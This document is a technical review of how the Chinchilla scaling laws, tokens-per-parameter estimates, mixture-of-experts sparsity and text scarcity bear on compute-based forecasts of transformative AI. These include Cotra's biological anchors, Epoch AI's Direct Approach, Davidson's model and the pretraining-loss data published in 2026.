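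### What over-training implies when running cost is fixed

Cotra's framework fixes the compute needed to run the model, since F comes from the brain. A developer who could choose the model's size would start to prefer a bigger one at 20 tokens per parameter, but a model fixed at brain size would keep improving well past that ratio. By the corrected formula, raising the ratio from 20 to 400 at 3e14 parameters removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss and takes 20 times the training compute.

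It would still be a mistake to raise Cotra's estimates 20-fold by putting today's ratio of 400 into her formula. Developers accept such ratios so that they can use smaller models, but her formula fixes the model's size. A developer could match a compute-optimal brain-sized model with one half the size by using 2.5 times as much data, which would raise total training compute by only 26%. Over-training therefore suggests that a transformative model could run on less computation than the brain, more than it suggests that training one would take 20 times as much compute as Cotra estimated.

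A fixed running budget doesn't determine the model's size, because a developer can spend it on several attempts by a smaller model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. They fixed the training and running budgets, then chose the model size, the amount of data and the number of attempts together. The best models were much smaller than Chinchilla recommends and had far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Such models outperformed Chinchilla-style ones when the team trained them.

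In Cotra's framework, this would mean dividing F among many attempts by a model with far fewer than 3e14 parameters. If 100 attempts by a model a hundredth of the size could do the same task, training would take a hundredth of the compute even at 2,000 tokens per parameter. But Roberts and colleagues count a question as solved if any attempt is right, and many real tasks have no easy way to pick out the right attempt. They also used test questions simple enough for very small models.

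### How much the optimum itself varies

Developers depart from the optimum by over-training, but studies also disagree about where it is. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an optimum of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two large collections of web text. The ratio showed no clear trend with compute and hardly changed with the method of selecting the text. This is some evidence that data quality affects the ratio less than one might expect, although choosing better text can still lower the loss.

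The best number of tokens per parameter depends heavily on the tokenizer. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,300 models with up to 7 billion parameters, varying how much text each token holds. For English, the best amount of training data stayed near 60 bytes per parameter. This is about 13 tokens per parameter with the Llama 3 tokenizer, which averages 4.57 bytes per token. It is about 10 with a tokenizer that lets one token cover several words, and nearly 60 for a model that reads single characters.

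Bytes aren't quite the right unit either. The best ratio was 58 bytes per parameter for French but 96 for Russian and Hindi, whose scripts take more bytes for the same content. When Limisiewicz and colleagues also doubled the length of English text by inserting meaningless bytes, the best ratio rose by about half. A forecaster applying the law to video or actions in a game has even less guidance about what to count.

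Two other estimates are further from 20. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) gives only about 5 tokens per parameter for ordinary models. Shuai and colleagues at Huawei estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model should be trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, or 110 per parameter. Varying the batch size (the amount of text processed before each update) from 1 million to 32 million tokens didn't change the lowest loss they could reach with a given amount of compute, so batch size probably doesn't explain their high ratio. But their estimate deserves less weight than the others, because they fitted this law to only five model sizes, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters, and read the best points off the loss curves of long runs, as Kaplan had.

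| Estimate | Tokens per parameter | Tokens for 3e14 parameters at that ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, ordinary models at 1e22 FLOP | 5 | 1.4e15 |
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | 10 to 12 | 3.0e15 to 3.6e15 |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues, Llama 3 tokenizer | 13 | 3.9e15 |
| Chinchilla law | 20 | 6e15 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, at 402 billion parameters | 41 | 1.2e16 |
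| Shuai and colleagues, at 70 billion parameters | 110 | 3.3e16 |

The highest estimate of tokens per parameter is 23 times the lowest if each ratio stays constant up to brain size. The gap widens to about 170-fold if each ratio instead changes with model size according to its own scaling law's exponent, because the lowest estimate then falls to about 2 tokens per parameter and the highest rises to 400. Meta's ratio would rise to 96.

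Meta's figure is probably too high, though. Czech and colleagues found that the fixed-budget method gives 60% more tokens than a direct fit to Meta's runs. For the same compute, 60% more tokens means a model 1.6 times smaller, so the direct fit would give about 16 tokens per parameter. That puts most of the better-supported estimates between 10 and 20. Using 10 instead of 20 would halve the compute estimate for a brain-sized model.

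### Total parameters or active ones?

Many large models are now mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. These models therefore have two parameter counts, the total and the number active on each token. DBRX, for example, has 132 billion parameters, uses 36 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a personal list of open-weight models. That is 91 tokens per total parameter and 333 per active parameter.

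Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, because idle parameters add no computation. The best amount of data depends on both the active and total counts. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that for a fixed compute budget, the best total count rises and the best active count falls as the share of idle parameters grows. Each token then takes less compute, so the model trains on more tokens. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found the same trends at Amazon with models of up to 79 billion total parameters.

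In both studies, loss kept falling as models became sparser throughout the tested range, so counting only FLOP gives no limit on sparsity. Sarkar and colleagues found a limit when they also accounted for the hardware. Very sparse models keep chips less busy, so a cluster completes less training in the same number of days. The best model for a given cluster is therefore less sparse than the best model for a given number of FLOP.

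Ludziejewski and colleagues give optimal token counts for different numbers of experts, from which the ratios follow.

| Training compute | Tokens per parameter, ordinary model | Tokens per active parameter, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1e20 FLOP | 5.7 | 37 |
| 1e21 FLOP | 5.1 | 20 |
| 1e22 FLOP | 4.7 | 11 |

With 32 experts, the model needs more data per active parameter, but the difference shrinks from 6.5-fold to 2.4-fold over this range. If the trends continued, the difference would disappear before 1e24 FLOP, which is far below brain scale.

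By these figures, an ordinary model with 5.7 billion parameters should train on 29 billion tokens. Interpolating between the entries for 32 experts gives about 88 billion tokens for a model with 5.7 billion active parameters. The 32-expert model has roughly 20 times as many parameters in total but needs only three times as much data. A data rule based on the total count would overstate its needs about sevenfold, while one based on the active count would understate them threefold.

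So the active count is the better single choice, and theory supports this. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives a bound on a model's error in which training data must grow with the active count. The number of experts appears only inside a logarithm, in the term for learning where to send each token.

The active count also suits Cotra's framework, which derives the parameter count from F, a measure of computation. A sparse model that matched the brain's computation would have about 3e14 active parameters and perhaps many times more in total. On the evidence so far, its sparsity would increase the training data needed by a small factor, or not at all if the difference does vanish at scale. Abnar and colleagues found that their sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss, possibly because they do less computation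 per token. This is another reason to prioritize matching the brain's computation over matching its storage.

### Is there enough text?

The Chinchilla figure for a brain-sized model, 6e15 tokens, far exceeds the estimated stock of public human-written text. In 2024, Epoch AI put that stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The model would need 20 times the central estimate and six times the top of the range. The supply also grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web text, compared with a fourfold yearly increase in pretraining compute. At 3% a year, a 20-fold increase in text would take about a century.

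Repeating the text helps up to a point. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes a 2023 result that up to about four passes over the same data are nearly as good as new data, further passes help meaningfully until about 16, and the gains end at around 40. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens give 1.2e15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model a fifth the size of Cotra's central model, which would need 20 passes.

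Twenty passes may be too many for a model that large. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and found that larger models overfit repeated data faster. They add a penalty to the loss formula, which in its simplest version is

P·R·N/U

P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra passes and U is the number of unique tokens. Under this formula, repeating data can make the model worse, whereas under the 2023 formula the benefit of repetition only falls to zero.

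Lovelace and colleagues tested a four-parameter version of the formula by training the models it recommends. With 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the Chinchilla law (treating repeats as new text) recommends 700 million parameters and 10 passes over the data. Their law recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model predicted text clearly better than the Chinchilla one. Across their three tests, the models their law recommended had 1.4 to 4.4 parameters per unique token and were trained for three to five passes.

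A brain-sized model trained on all public text would have about one parameter per unique token. With five passes over that text, it would train on 1.5e15 tokens, or 5 per parameter, and take a quarter of the compute that the Chinchilla ratio implies. A shortage of text could therefore lower the training compute for a model of fixed size, but the model would be worse, possibly by more than these small experiments suggest. In its simplest version, the overfitting penalty doesn't shrink when N and U grow together, while the other two penalties do, so at brain size it could easily become the largest of the three.

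Different training methods can get more out of the same data. Lovelace and colleagues cut the overfitting penalty by about 70% with strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Kim and colleagues studied training with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens. They found that the best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and that averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. They estimate that the ordinary recipe, which already repeats its data, would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss.

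If that gain held for 300 trillion tokens, those tokens would be worth about 1.6e15 under the ordinary recipe, and four passes over 1.6e15 tokens would supply the full 6e15. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with more data, but their main experiments used about a millionth of the world's text. The figure of 5.17 is also the limit as both the size and the number of models go to infinity. The method needs less text because it uses more compute, which is the quantity Cotra's forecast estimates.

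How much developers repeat data depends on prices. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) derives a loss formula that separates unique examples from repeated ones and can include the cost of obtaining data. The formula gives the Chinchilla split when data is free, but the best choice shifts towards smaller collections and more passes as data becomes expensive. Cotra's assumption that data costs almost nothing is hard to defend for a model that needs 20 times as much text as exists.

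Developers can also generate text with other models. Kim and colleagues report an encouraging small-scale result, in which a model with 300 million parameters outperformed its same-sized teacher by learning from the teacher's predictions. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists model collapse among the risks of synthetic data. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when models learn from other models' output. The data-limited laws described here don't include a estimate of how many fresh tokens a synthetic token is worth, so nobody can yet say whether synthetic text could fill a gap of this size.

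The amount of available text directly limits only the shortest horizons. At the medium-horizon median, each data point is nearly nine hours of experience, and no archive holds anything close to the 6e15 required. If everyone on Earth completed one such task every day, collecting that many would take about 2,000 years. Either most of the data points would have to come from simulations and the model's own practice, or the model would have to learn long tasks from far fewer examples than the scaling law for text implies.

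## How did later compute forecasts use the updated laws?

After 2022, forecasters mostly stopped asking how much data a brain-sized model needs. Some used the Chinchilla loss formula to work out how much compute a given level of performance takes. Others used a single number for the compute requirement and focused on how fast compute would grow, which was the part Cotra's forecast got most wrong.

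### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu's *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) made the fullest use of the loss formula. Its method, the Direct Approach, extrapolates a model's performance without comparing the model to a brain. The method estimates the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, so a better split between parameters and data can only lower the estimate.

They start by assuming that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good at the work as the scientists are. They then have to work out what loss a model would need to meet this standard.

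Barnett and Besiroglu interpret E, the minimum loss in the Chinchilla formula, as the unpredictability of the text itself. The reducible loss above E is then the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

The KL divergence is also the rate at which a perfect judge gathers evidence about whether a person or a model wrote a passage. Suppose the judge knows both sets of probabilities exactly and starts with even odds. Each token of human text then moves the log odds towards the right answer by the reducible loss, on average. The judge stops at 90% confidence, when the odds are nine to one and the log odds are about 2.2. One time in ten the judge stops at the wrong answer, so the average evidence needed is lower, at about 1.76.

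People miss most of this evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a slowdown factor, S. The number of tokens a human judge needs, which they call the model's k-performance, is then roughly

k = 1.76·S/(L − E)

Epoch AI illustrates the idea with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to identify a model, and most games end sooner, the model is practically a grandmaster in any one game. For science, Epoch AI used the length of a typical paper, about 5,600 tokens, as a guide and polled its staff. The poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for k, with a midpoint of about 21,000. The median for S was 53.

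With both midpoints, the reducible loss has to fall to 1.76 × 53/21,000, or about 0.0044. The loss formula then gives the model that reaches this loss with the least training compute.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.1e15 | 2.1e15 |
| Tokens | 4.7e18 | 2.3e16 |
| Tokens per parameter | 1,100 | 11 |
| Training FLOP | 1.2e35 | 2.9e32 |

The Direct Approach estimates model size without reference to the brain. Even with the corrected constants, its model has about seven times as many parameters as Cotra's central brain-sized model, and its compute falls between her short-horizon and medium-horizon medians.

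### A soft upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound because a model doesn't have to be indistinguishable from people to do their work. A Go program, for example, can play far better than people and still be easy to tell apart from them. A developer may also find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating researchers word for word. Epoch AI calls the bound soft, and thinks it is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude above the real requirement if current kinds of models remain dominant.

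Epoch AI turns a bound into a central estimate by multiplying each requirement's distance from 1e25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, so that 1e32 becomes 1e30. It also lowers the probability of requirements near 1e25 FLOP, because the largest training run at the time was that size and had not produced a transformative model. It then adds projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms. The default settings give a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI says these figures are not its authors' overall views on timing.

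The factor of five sevenths is a judgement call, and so are the two inputs from the poll, which affect the result even more. Under the corrected formula, a tenfold increase in k, or a tenfold decrease in S, multiplies the compute by about 400,000. Epoch AI's 15th and 85th percentiles for S are about 10 and 290, a difference that changes the compute by eight orders of magnitude.

*Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' 2024 explanation of the method, shows how two assumptions affect the forecast date. Epoch AI's online model had a median of 2033 at the time. Raising the range for k tenfold, as if a model had to fool a judge for ten papers instead of one, moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than a perfect judge moved it to 2076.

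Barnett and Besiroglu criticise biological anchors for a distribution that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, but their own isn't much narrower. Their better argument is that simple experiments could narrow theirs, while Cotra's horizon length has no comparably simple test. They propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time, paying them for speed and good calibration, and recording how many words they read before they are 90% sure whether a person wrote it. Dividing that number by the number a perfect judge would need gives S.

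A harder problem is whether E, the floor on loss in the fitted law, is the true unpredictability of text or only the lowest loss that one kind of network can reach. The calculation uses only the loss above E, so the value of E doesn't affect it, but this distinction does. If DeepMind's networks would level off even 0.0044 above the true unpredictability, no amount of compute would get them to the central target. The published and corrected fits differ by 0.13 in their estimates of E, about thirty times that margin.

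### What the corrected constants changed

Convergence Analysis put Epoch AI's corrected constants into the notebook that accompanies Barnett and Besiroglu's paper.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Median training FLOP | 1e36 | 1e34 |
| Median year | 2054 | 2044 |
| Chance by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Chance by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Chance by 2100 | 83% | 89% |

The correction shortens the forecast because the faulty fit made loss fall too slowly as data increased. With the faulty data exponent q of 0.28, removing the last few thousandths of loss takes more than a thousand tokens per parameter. With the corrected value of 0.37, it takes about a two-hundredth as many tokens. The correction lowers the point estimates from the two midpoints by 2.6 orders of magnitude, slightly more than it lowers the notebook's medians.

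An error in curve fitting moved the Direct Approach's estimate by about as much as Finnveden's correction moved Cotra's, but in the opposite direction. The shift in the Direct Approach depended on how fast loss falls with scale more than on the ratio of tokens to parameters. Cotra's formula doesn't use that rate once she has fixed the size of the model.

Convergence Analysis warns against reading 2044 as an updated forecast, because the notebook and the online model don't match. It suspects that they use different values for k and S, among other things. But the published midpoints for k and S are nearly identical in the two, so the five-sevenths adjustment and different growth assumptions are more likely causes. If so, those choices explain the gap between the notebook's 2054 and the online model's 2033, which is twice as large as the effect of correcting the law.

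(Epoch AI's page also gives A as 306, where DeepMind's paper has 406. If this isn't a misprint, it cuts the requirement by slightly more than half, which hardly registers here.)

### Loss on text and ability at tasks

The main objection to the Direct Approach is that loss on text may be a poor guide to what a model can do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and which the loss doesn't measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became much more capable.

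Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress isn't reflected in loss. Among downloadable reasoning models, scores on a combined benchmark index rose over time even when their base model's loss stayed fixed. They rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. This suggests that a forecast based on loss would miss about half of recent progress, though Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

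This weakens the Direct Approach as an estimate but not as an upper bound. Reinforcement learning lets a model do a task at a higher loss than imitation would require, and may make its writing easier to recognise as a model's. The true requirement is then further below the bound, and the gap grows every year. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). If they are right, the loss required is far more than 0.0044 above the floor.

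Another version of the objection could undermine the bound itself. Scientific papers describe the results of experiments, and a model could learn to write convincing ones without being able to discover anything. Barnett and Besiroglu would reply that a good enough judge would catch this, but the judge in their central estimate is 53 times slower than a perfect one and only has to be fooled for about 21,000 tokens, so it may never check whether the results are true. In addition, DeepMind measured its scaling law on general text, and nobody has shown that loss on scientific papers falls in the same way.

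Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling law experiments and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can still forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is a reasonable measure of the base model, and the main mistake in the Direct Approach is treating the base model as the whole system.

### Tom Davidson's training requirement

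Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model is closer to Cotra's. It keeps her comparison between the compute needed for training and the compute developers can afford, and adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI contrasts its own model, which extrapolates past trends in spending, chips and algorithms, with Davidson's, which models the economic processes behind those trends.

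Davidson's model represents the training requirement as one adjustable number, the FLOP needed with the algorithms of a given year. The model doesn't include a parameter count or a rule for how much data is needed, so the requirement can come from biological anchors, the Direct Approach or any other source. One forecaster who entered 1e30 and 1e35 FLOP got dates of roughly 2029 and 2044, an average delay of about three years for each tenfold increase in the requirement.

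With this design, the Chinchilla law can affect the forecast only through the number someone enters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Davidson's update moved the median from 2053 to 2043. It attributes the change to self-improvement and doesn't mention a correction for Chinchilla. Correcting for Chinchilla with model size held fixed would have raised the requirement and pushed the date later. If Davidson made that correction, the effect of self-improvement more than outweighed it. If he didn't, any requirement carried over from Cotra's report would still contain her 2020 data rule. If the model has to be brain-sized, correcting that rule would add roughly three to eight years, at three years per order of magnitude.

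### The data rule beside the growth error

In his retrospective, Scott Alexander says Cotra's forecast date was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed training would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but researchers made it about 3.0 times as efficient. He doesn't list the rule for how much training data a model needs among the errors.

Cotra based her assumption mostly on one study by Hernandez and Brown of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less compute, which is a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy problem with few improvements left to find, while progress at the frontier was much faster.

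A halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold improvement per year. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 1.7 and 3.0 accounts for about 70% of the total error, and Cotra's decision to slow the rate from 1.7 to 1.3 accounts for the other 30%. Her rate would still have been far too slow if she had used the study's figure unchanged.

An error in a growth rate compounds, unlike an error in the data rule, which affects the forecast only once. The figures below compare these errors, starting from 2020 and assuming the measured rates continue to 2030.

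| Error | By 2025 | By 2030 | Effect on Cotra's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (3.0 times a year, not 1.3) | 1.8 OOM | 3.6 OOM | Too late |
| All growth in effective compute (10.7 times, not 3.6) | 2.4 OOM | 4.7 OOM | Too late |
| Data rule, with model size fixed | 1 to 2.5 OOM | 1 to 2.5 OOM | Too early |

The error in algorithmic progress reaches one order of magnitude in a little under three years and 2.5 orders of magnitude in about seven. The two errors were therefore about the same size in 2025 and pointed in opposite directions. But anyone forecasting past 2027 is better off correcting the growth rate first, whichever reading of Cotra's data rule they prefer.

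John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measured growth rates, and the estimated date moved from 2043 to 2030. At those rates, any correction to the data rule would move the date much less.

Alexander could compare Cotra's growth rates with five years of records, but he could not check her estimate of how much data a model with 3e14 parameters needs, because nobody has trained one. The rule's absence from his retrospective is therefore not evidence that the rule was right.

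Alexander also confuses the horizon in Cotra's formula, which is the amount of experience behind one training data point, with the length of the tasks a model can complete. He argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But a model trained mostly on next-token predictions might complete tasks that take hours, and its training compute would still be closest to the short-horizon estimate. His broader point still holds. GPT-3 and the middle of Cotra's range are twelve orders of magnitude apart, so an error of one or two in the requirement matters less than how fast that gap closes.

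### The loss data of November 2026

Until recently, forecasters could only guess how the leading companies' losses were changing. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued for using loss as a shared measure of progress. Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's curve, which also shows loss falling over time.

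OpenAI reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss in the scaling laws. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

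OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Two days later, the evaluation group METR, where Cotra now works, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

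A forecast with fixed constants and steady growth in compute would instead have predicted that loss falls by less each year, because steady growth removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss each year.

The formula can be used to convert the break into growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms). With the corrected exponents and the best split of compute between model size and data, reducible loss is proportional to C^-0.178. The table starts from a loss of 0.90, close to that of OpenAI's models before the break. The calculation assumes that the exponents for web text also hold for code. The estimated growth depends on the loss floor, which is unknown.

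| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.50 | 1.4 times | 16 times |
| 0.65 | 1.7 times | 240 times |

The figures in the middle column are all well below the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured for the industry. Either OpenAI's pretraining compute grew much more slowly than that for three years, or its models' loss on code falls much less with added compute than the Chinchilla formula implies.

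gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for the first explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its problems, the company could apply all of that research and also use computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. On this account the steep section is mostly catching up, and a fairer rate comes from the whole period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model that scored 0.76, in about September 2026, loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, only twice the earlier rate.

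This is the more cautious reading, and the timing supports it. If it is right, forecasters shouldn't extend the 2026 slope for many years. But it doesn't rule out a real acceleration on top of the catching up, and OpenAI thinks many advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

Some of the change may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits its test set is small. The test set also contains only code, so training on a larger share of code could lower the loss without making the model better at anything else.

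### Forecasts that use fixed constants

The Chinchilla constants describe one training recipe from 2022. Forecasters usually account for later improvements by multiplying compute by an efficiency factor that grows each year, while keeping the exponents fixed. This works if a new algorithm saves the same percentage of compute at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses the many innovations whose savings vary with scale, and gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient.

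Gains of this kind make the loss curve steeper. The Direct Approach is very sensitive to steepness because its central compute requirement is almost nine orders of magnitude above Chinchilla's training compute. If reducible loss fell from Chinchilla's level with an exponent 10% larger than the corrected fit implies, the requirement would fall about sixfold, from 2.9e32 to about 5e31 FLOP. An exponent difference that small would be hard to detect in a set of training runs.

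Cotra's forecast has a different weakness. Its data rule doesn't depend on the loss curve, so a change in the curve doesn't directly affect her data requirement. But if the 2026 gains come from models learning more per token, a model of fixed size may need less data than either her rule or the Chinchilla law suggests. If the gains come from bigger models and more text, both rules could still hold.

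OpenAI's chart can't settle this because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP, which would at least separate the effect of more compute from the effect of using it better. To refit the loss formula or test the data rule, forecasters would also need each model's parameter count and number of training tokens.
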